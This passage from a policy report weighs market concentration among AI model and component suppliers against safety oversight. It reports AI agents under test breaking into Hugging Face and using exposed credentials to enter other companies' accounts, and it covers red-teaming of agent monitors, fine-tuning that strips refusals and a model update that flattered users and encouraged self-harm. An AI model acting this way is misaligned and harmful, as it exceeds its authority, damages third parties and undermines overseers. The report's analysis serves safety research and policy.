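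The report's foreword compares these models with network equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee called that equipment a threat in 2012, but phone companies, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. If that account is right, a public warning from Congress did little to change what companies bought, much as Stallman would have expected. The committee behind the report has a reason to stress this, since it is arguing for government action.

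The warnings about Chinese models have had no visible effect on usage through Vercel's gateway either. The open-weight share there roughly doubled between the July data and October, and the four open-weight developers that Vercel counted in July were all Chinese. The warnings may have had more effect on banks, defence contractors and other firms that depend on government approval, but gateway data would largely miss their choices.

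A government ban on models such as DeepSeek's could push buyers toward closed models, which their own security fears have not done. The House report says that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance buyers want. In OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for early December, the only American open-weight model in the top ten was NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, in ninth place. Customers who lost access to DeepSeek would therefore have to accept a weaker open model or pay more for a closed one, and many would probably choose the closed one. Closed suppliers would then gain share through a government decision made for a stated security reason, which resembles Chrome's store-only rule of 2014. The report's first group of recommendations is to build an American alternative, which would weaken this effect if it succeeded.

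### Why stated reasons and actual use differ

Surveys and gateway data can give different but accurate pictures of open-model use, because surveys usually count each person or company once, while gateway data measure tokens. Constellation Research notes that only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers used an open-weight model in June, when open models handled 29% of all tokens on Vercel's gateway. A few heavy users can account for much of the difference.

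The executives in the a16z survey may also not be the people who choose the models. They set budgets and sign contracts, while developers often pick the model for a particular task. Some companies may use Chinese models without knowing it because a supplier has built one into a product. An executive could sincerely report a preference for closed models while the company's customer-service software runs on DeepSeek.

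Buyers who express security concerns on a survey may still choose open models, because a closed model can cost eight times as much per token. Suppose a company spends $100,000 a year on an open model and would spend $800,000 on a closed one. If it expects the open model to add a 5% yearly chance of a breach costing $4 million, the expected loss is $200,000, well below the $700,000 it saves by staying. A smaller company that spends $10,000 a year and faces the same risk would do better to switch, because the extra $70,000 is less than the expected loss. Heavy users thus have the most reason to keep using open models despite their concerns, and they also weigh most heavily in the token figures.

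Buyers can also act on their concerns without changing suppliers. McKinsey found organisations responding with stronger controls on their software supply chains, outside evaluation of models and limits on what the models may do. OpenAI likewise stayed on npm after the TanStack attack. In such cases, a survey would record the company's concern, but usage data would show no change even though the company had acted.

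SlashData found that 73% of professional developers who used closed models at large enterprises had them in production, against 54% at small businesses. For open models, the figure barely changed with company size, ranging from 53% to 57%. SlashData concludes that tools for running open models are immature, because large firms' money and staff would otherwise help them put more of these models into production. The figures also fit another explanation. Large firms have security and legal departments that must approve what goes into production, and these may favour a supplier that signs a contract. In the a16z survey, 65% of companies preferred established suppliers of AI applications when available, citing trust, integration with existing systems and simpler purchasing.

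### What buyers would pay for safety

The extra price of a closed model is not a useful measure of how much buyers value security. A customer who pays $6 for a closed model instead of $1 for an equally good open one must value its other advantages at $5 or more. Security might account for all of that or none of it, because the customer also gets a familiar brand and a contract, and avoids having to switch.

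A choice experiment could separate the value buyers place on security from the value they place on brand and support. Researchers would show buyers pairs of offers for the same model that differ only in price and security checks. If half the buyers chose an independently audited version at $1.30 per million tokens over an unaudited one at $1, the audit would be worth 30 cents per million tokens to the median buyer. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment for AI models or components. Without one, claims that the market will pay for safer components rest on surveys that don't ask about price and on prices that also reflect much besides security.

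There also seems to be no published study of whether use of an AI component fell after a well-known attack. The closest case in the gateway data is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which returned to Vercel's gateway on 1 July after a three-week suspension caused by export controls, not an attack. Its daily volume went back to almost exactly the earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it that month had not used it before. Vercel concludes that the customers were different, which is a little too strong because the figure does not show what share of the earlier teams came back. If 100 teams had used the model before, and all of them returned along with 900 new ones, nine in ten would still be new.

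LiteLLM would be a good case to study because its download counts are public and could be compared with those of Python libraries that were not attacked. Downloads might react slowly, though, since many come from automated systems that keep installing the package until someone changes their settings. A better measure would be how many of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM in March have since dropped it, because someone has to decide to remove a dependency.

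The same study could check where those projects went. Some may have moved to a hosted gateway such as Vercel's or OpenRouter's, which does much the same job but doesn't require customers to install software. Vercel's token volume doubled between May and July, though its report doesn't show where new customers came from, and cheaper models would explain much of the growth. The payments firm Stripe agreed in August to buy OpenRouter. If attacks on open libraries sent developers to hosted gateways, the gateway market could become more concentrated even as the models it carries became more open.

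## What concentration would do to safety oversight

Safety oversight is the ability of companies, regulators and outside researchers to notice when an AI system does harm, or helps someone else do harm, and to step in. It depends on powers like those a gateway's owner gains when a developer replaces an installed library with a hosted gateway: the owner can see every request and cut off any customer. Concentration could help oversight by leaving fewer suppliers to watch, but it could also hurt, because more people would be exposed to the same supplier's mistakes and rely on what that supplier chooses to reveal.

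Most of the oversight powers come from hosting or gatekeeping, not from market share. A company that runs a model on its own servers can log its use, block customers and withdraw the model whether it has 2% of the market or 80%. With a larger share, each of its decisions, right or wrong, affects more people.

### Powers that come with control

Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days when they use Claude Fable 5, the model it released in June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the records help the company study jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, and acknowledges that the rule hurts the company with customers. Confidentiality is one of the main reasons buyers choose open models, so logging for safety may push some of them toward models whose use nobody logs.

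Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and August 2026 the company used its monitoring to disrupt operations in seven areas, including hacking, fraud and biological misuse, and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate. Because Anthropic chose the cases, they are good evidence that monitoring catches some misuse but don't show how much it misses.

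Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of the year, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of those appealed. If the same share of all bans were mistaken, 1.2 million accounts would have been banned in error, though people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal. The 11.4 million bans cover every kind of violation, including use from countries Anthropic doesn't serve, and one person can hold many accounts. Nobody knows how many of the banned users opened another account or moved to an open-weight model.

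Some vetted stores can also remove a component from users' machines. In February 2025 Microsoft withdrew two visual themes with nearly nine million installs from the marketplace for its VS Code editor, and the editor uninstalled them for its users. Microsoft soon concluded that it had flagged the developer by mistake, apologised and restored the themes. Removal from skills.sh left the cloned skills on the machines of everyone who had already installed them. A store with Microsoft's power could have stopped those skills within hours, but a mistaken removal by such a store can also affect millions of people.

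The maker of a hosted model can replace it for everyone. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. After outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

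### Answering to a government

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its more powerful relative, Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers the same day. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls this the first time a government's intervention had suspended general access to a model. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after adding safeguards that passed some cybersecurity questions to a weaker model.

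The case shows how quickly a government can act through a single supplier, and how little it may have to explain. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. It said the weakness it believed was at issue was narrow and let users do only what they could already do with other public models. It also said governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Users in other countries lost the model too, and had no say in the decision.

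The EU has written its process down. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the powers the European Commission has held over makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test models itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and companies can also be fined for misleading answers. At the end of August the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, to more than 30 companies. A spokesman said in September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, but so far this is only a warning.

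The simplest argument that concentration helps oversight is that a regulator has less work supervising three companies than thirty. This applies mainly to the few developers whose models are dangerous enough to need individual attention, because no regulator could examine a million agent skills one at a time, whoever published them.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can copy, change and redistribute them. Casper and colleagues explain that users can switch off filters outside the model. They can also remove its built-in refusals by fine-tuning, which means training it further on their own examples. People have already modified thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

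*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) points out that a host can send a fix to all its users, while a fix to an open-weight model works only where developers choose to adopt it. Some Log4j users likewise kept downloading vulnerable versions long after a fix for Log4Shell was available. A flaw in a popular base model also passes into the products built on it.

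Developers' control over their models matters most for dangerous capabilities. The second update to the International AI Safety Report (2025) notes that three leading developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help people make biological weapons. Some of those safeguards work only while the developer controls the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the British and US governments regard restricting open releases as one of the strongest safeguards, yet have no clear procedure for deciding when to use it.

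Even so, the loss of control is only partial. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, and Casper and colleagues accept that a model becomes much harder to reach when hosts stop serving it. Tse and colleagues add that the largest models need so much computing power and expertise that mainly well-resourced actors could run or retrain them for harm. A request to the main hosts might therefore cut off most ordinary users of a faulty model, though not a determined attacker. (Tse's framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models.)

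Developers can also stage a release by first offering the model through their own servers, watching for unexpected uses and then deciding whether to publish the weights. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* likewise rejects a simple choice between open and closed. Staging would have caught GPT-4o's flattery, which testers noticed after release. Staging is less useful against misuse that begins only when people can alter the weights.

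### Depending on one supplier

The classic argument against relying on one supplier appears in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report by seven security specialists on Microsoft's dominance. Its introduction, which Mandl (2003) posted to a mailing list, argued that because most computers ran Microsoft's systems, most were open to the same viruses and worms at the same time. The proposed remedy was to avoid "monoculture", a term borrowed from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop of identical plants.

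EDRi, a European digital-rights group, reported that the specialists wanted governments to treat competition policy as part of security policy. A trade association that included Microsoft's rivals published the specialists' report. Daniel Geer, one of the specialists, lost his job at the security firm @stake over the report. The firm said he had not obtained its approval.

Microsoft later adopted a milder remedy. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) describes Microsoft's plan to scramble code in Windows Vista so that an attack that worked on one machine would be less likely to work on the next. Geer felt vindicated but said that the risks remained. A dominant supplier can thus create some variety within its own product, but this doesn't help when the supplier sends every customer the same mistake.

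Whether several suppliers are safer than one depends on the kind of harm. Suppose each supplier has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a year and 100 hospitals need the service. With one supplier, there is a 1% chance that all 100 hospitals lose the service together. With ten independent suppliers serving ten hospitals each, the average number of hospitals affected is still one a year, but the chance that all 100 lose the service together is practically zero. Patients can go elsewhere when ten hospitals are affected, so these smaller failures do less damage.

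If each supplier holds a model that could help someone build a weapon, a single theft of model weights is enough to do the damage. When each supplier has an independent 1% chance of theft, the chance of at least one theft among ten suppliers is about 9.6%. This is a reason to have few holders of the most dangerous models, but not a reason to have few publishers of packages or skills.

On 19 July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. The American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024) stressed that the outage was not an attack. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, under 1% of all Windows machines, and attributed the wide disruption to the kind of organisation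 that used CrowdStrike. A regulator looking for risky dependence would therefore need to know a firm's share within hospitals, airlines and similar services, since CrowdStrike's share of all devices would have made it look unimportant.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines needed repair by hand. The faulty update broke them all at once because the firm could update every machine simultaneously, an ability that also makes a security product useful against new attacks. Sending the update to a few machines first would have reduced the damage without changing the number of suppliers.

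Supporters of closed platforms can cite the same case. Microsoft told the *Wall Street Journal* that it could not shut security firms out of the core of Windows, as Apple does on the Mac, because it promised the European Commission in 2009 to give them equal access. A closed Windows might have prevented this crash, but it would have left Microsoft as the only firm able to protect that part of the system.

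### Different companies, similar mistakes

Having several suppliers helps only if they fail at different times and in different ways. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on hundreds of language models by measuring how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Collection of answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance | Extra agreement if one company made both |
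|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% | 6.6 points |
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% | 2.2 points |

The last column holds the models' accuracy constant. Agreement was already about 27 to 30 points above chance on average, so having the same maker added little. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even when different companies had made them. A market with ten good models may therefore be less varied than it seems, and would lose less variety than expected by shrinking to three.

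The size of the effect depends on how much agreement one would expect by chance. Kim and colleagues assume that unconnected models would choose among the wrong answers at random, but some wrong answers are more common than others. If three-quarters of all errors on a question go to one option and the rest split evenly between two others, two unconnected models that are both wrong will agree 59% of the time, almost exactly the figure for Helm. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) generalizes this point and finds that measured monoculture can virtually disappear when the analyst changes the baseline. The choice of baseline matters less to someone who relies on a second model to catch the first one's mistakes, because that check fails whenever both models make the same mistake.

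Forecasting gives similar results. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors moved together perfectly. Part of this correlation comes from the events themselves, since a surprising outcome increases every forecaster's error.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) examined agents that all ran on the same model. N forecasters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to about N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.68 are therefore equivalent to 10/7.12, or about 1.4, independent agents. Together they were right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent at 70.2%.

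These results matter for vetting because marketplaces increasingly use language models to judge components, and two scanners built on similar models might miss the same attack. However, the four skill scanners that Gao and colleagues compared seldom agreed, so results from exam questions may not apply to malware detection.

Competition still protects customers against problems that affect only one company, such as an outage, a price rise or a government order. When Fable 5 became unavailable in June, other companies' models kept working. Cornelißen advises developers to build their software so that they can change models in the settings, and to practice switching to a second supplier or a model they run themselves.

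### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the largest model hub. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents took part over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found no sign that they had altered public models and verified that its published software was clean.

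The damage could have been much worse, because a change to a few popular base models would have spread to thousands of derivatives and products, as a poisoned package spreads through its dependents. Anyone can share models, but much of the sharing passes through this one hub, so an open market can also have a single point of failure.

The models that broke into Hugging Face came from OpenAI, a closed laboratory. OpenAI (2026) said that it had reduced the models' refusals for the test and left off the classifiers that normally block risky hacking. It also found that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other companies' services. A company that controls a model may therefore still be unable to contain it. Outsiders also depended on OpenAI to learn what had happened. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging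 Face announced the attack without knowing who was responsible, and that OpenAI identified its own models five days later.

Hugging Face's investigators first sent the attack records to hosted models, but the safeguards blocked them because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events using GLM-5.2, Z.AI's open-weight model, on their own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders wider access. In a market with only closed suppliers, every defender would need such permission, and smaller defenders might wait longest for it.

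### What outsiders can inspect

Open weights let researchers study a model without asking its maker for access. Some safety research requires a model's parameters and internal activity, which hosted services don't normally expose. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek R1, whose release allowed independent safety research on a model close to the best available. Others can also repeat an experiment on the same weights years later, whereas a company can change or retire a hosted model at any time.

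Anyone can inspect open components, but that doesn't ensure that anyone will. The Heartbleed bug was in OpenSSL's public code for two years before anyone reported it. Weights are also much harder to read than code, and researchers can't reproduce a model's training without the training data and training code.

Closed laboratories give far deeper access to far fewer people. In March 2026 Anthropic let a METR researcher, David Rein, spend three weeks attacking part of its system for monitoring its agents, according to METR (2026). From 21 July to 11 August Rein did the same at OpenAI with Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Rein and Kaufman (2026) report in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that they could read OpenAI's code, its monitors' instructions and its internal documents, and that they interviewed about a dozen staff. Both exercises found weaknesses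 in the monitoring that the companies had not known about.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also let outside investigators work on its premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, had six days. They state that, apart from exceptions they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. The Decoder reports what METR thinks such investigators need:

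- the ability to run every model involved and recreate the behaviour
- complete transcripts, or the test environments themselves
- interviews with staff
- automated searches of the training data, to see how often similar behaviour occurred there

No outsider could do this with an open-weight model, because downloading weights gives no access to staff or training records. But the company grants this access voluntarily and can end it. There are also few evaluators. METR staff took part in all three investigations, and Rein in two of them, so anything METR overlooks could affect what the public knows about two of the largest laboratories.

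Legal powers make evaluators less dependent on laboratories' goodwill. By September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses it access to a model. Competition may also help, because a laboratory that turns evaluators away looks worse when its rivals let them in, and that comparison would be lost if only one laboratory remained.

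### Safety without fewer suppliers

Several policies are meant to make components safer without changing the number of suppliers. For each policy, the table lists a case where it might have helped and one where it probably would not have.

| Policy | Might have helped | Would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Public funding of registries | LiteLLM, March 2026: PyPI took 72 minutes to act on the first report | Shai-Hulud: npm already had a wealthy owner |
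| Shared scanning and removal lists | Microsoft's Edge store, which kept extensions that Google had removed as malware | Letssendit, a harmful skill with no conventional malware |
| Publisher identity from a neutral body | ClawHub, where two accounts posted most of one collection of malicious skills | ChainDrop, which used a genuine maintainer's account |
| Minimum standards | ChainDrop, which ran from an installation script without asking the user | xz, where a trusted contributor hid the attack |
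| Liability with small-supplier exemptions | LiteLLM, October 2026: the company had failed to revoke an exposed key | ClawHavoc, whose authors were anonymous |

Germany has funded open-source maintenance through its Sovereign Tech Fund since 2022. A 2025 study commissioned by GitHub proposed an EU version with at least €350 million. Spread over a seven-year EU budget, that is €50 million a year, roughly ten times the Python Software Foundation's total annual spending. Companies have jointly funded such work since Heartbleed, but they can stop when their priorities change. Public money has the same weakness, and the foundation gave up a US grant because of the conditions attached. The best objection to more funding is that it has not kept worms out of npm, but it can still pay for someone to answer reports at night, which matters because a poisoned package can do its damage within hours.

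Marketplaces could also share what they find. The Open Source Security Foundation has kept a public database of malicious packages since 2023, and Firefox and Safari have long used Google's list of dangerous websites to warn their users. But one marketplace's mistake could then spread to the others. If every marketplace had automatically followed Microsoft's decision on the VS Code themes, an innocent developer would have been removed from all of them. Sharing evidence but letting each marketplace make its own decision would limit this risk, though small marketplaces may lack the staff to do so.

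F-Droid has suggested that Android users could choose among several bodies that verify developers' identities, instead of relying on Google alone. A non-profit can run checks at scale, as Let's Encrypt does when it confirms control of a domain automatically and for free. Sigstore, another Linux Foundation project, links a software release to the account that made it, and both npm and PyPI use it. But although Sigstore is neutral, it relies largely on accounts at large companies such as Google, Microsoft and GitHub to identify people. Identity checks also would not stop account takeovers such as the one behind ChainDrop.

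Tse and colleagues call for standards for open-weight releases and cite a Chinese standards body that wants clearer duties for developers and the communities that share their models. For package registries, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the Open Source Security Foundation published voluntary principles in 2024, with levels of protection that a registry can work up to. The Cyber Resilience Act makes some duties compulsory for commercial products. In economic models, a minimum requirement can make two suppliers as safe as one, but real suppliers may comply only formally, as many domains did with the email record that Google and Yahoo required. Formal compliance would be harder under a standard that tests results, for example by submitting imitation malware to a marketplace.

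The US National Cybersecurity Strategy of 2023 proposed making software companies liable for insecure products, but not the volunteers who write free components. Congress passed no such law before the administration changed in 2025. The EU has gone further with a new Product Liability Directive, which covers software sold from 9 December 2026 and exempts free software supplied outside a business. It also lets a small software maker and its business customer agree that the customer won't recover the cost of a claim from the maker. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so a firm that lost its keys to a poisoned package would have to rely on its contracts.

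Liability is meant to avoid concentration, but it is the policy most likely to cause it. A company that is liable for a bad component has a reason to buy from suppliers that can share the cost, which a hobbyist exempt from liability can't do. Websites reacted similarly to the EU's privacy law. An exemption protects small publishers from lawsuits but not from losing customers. Lawmakers could reduce that effect by excusing a company that had carried out a defined check on a component, whoever published it. An unknown author whose work passed the check would then be as safe a choice as a famous one.
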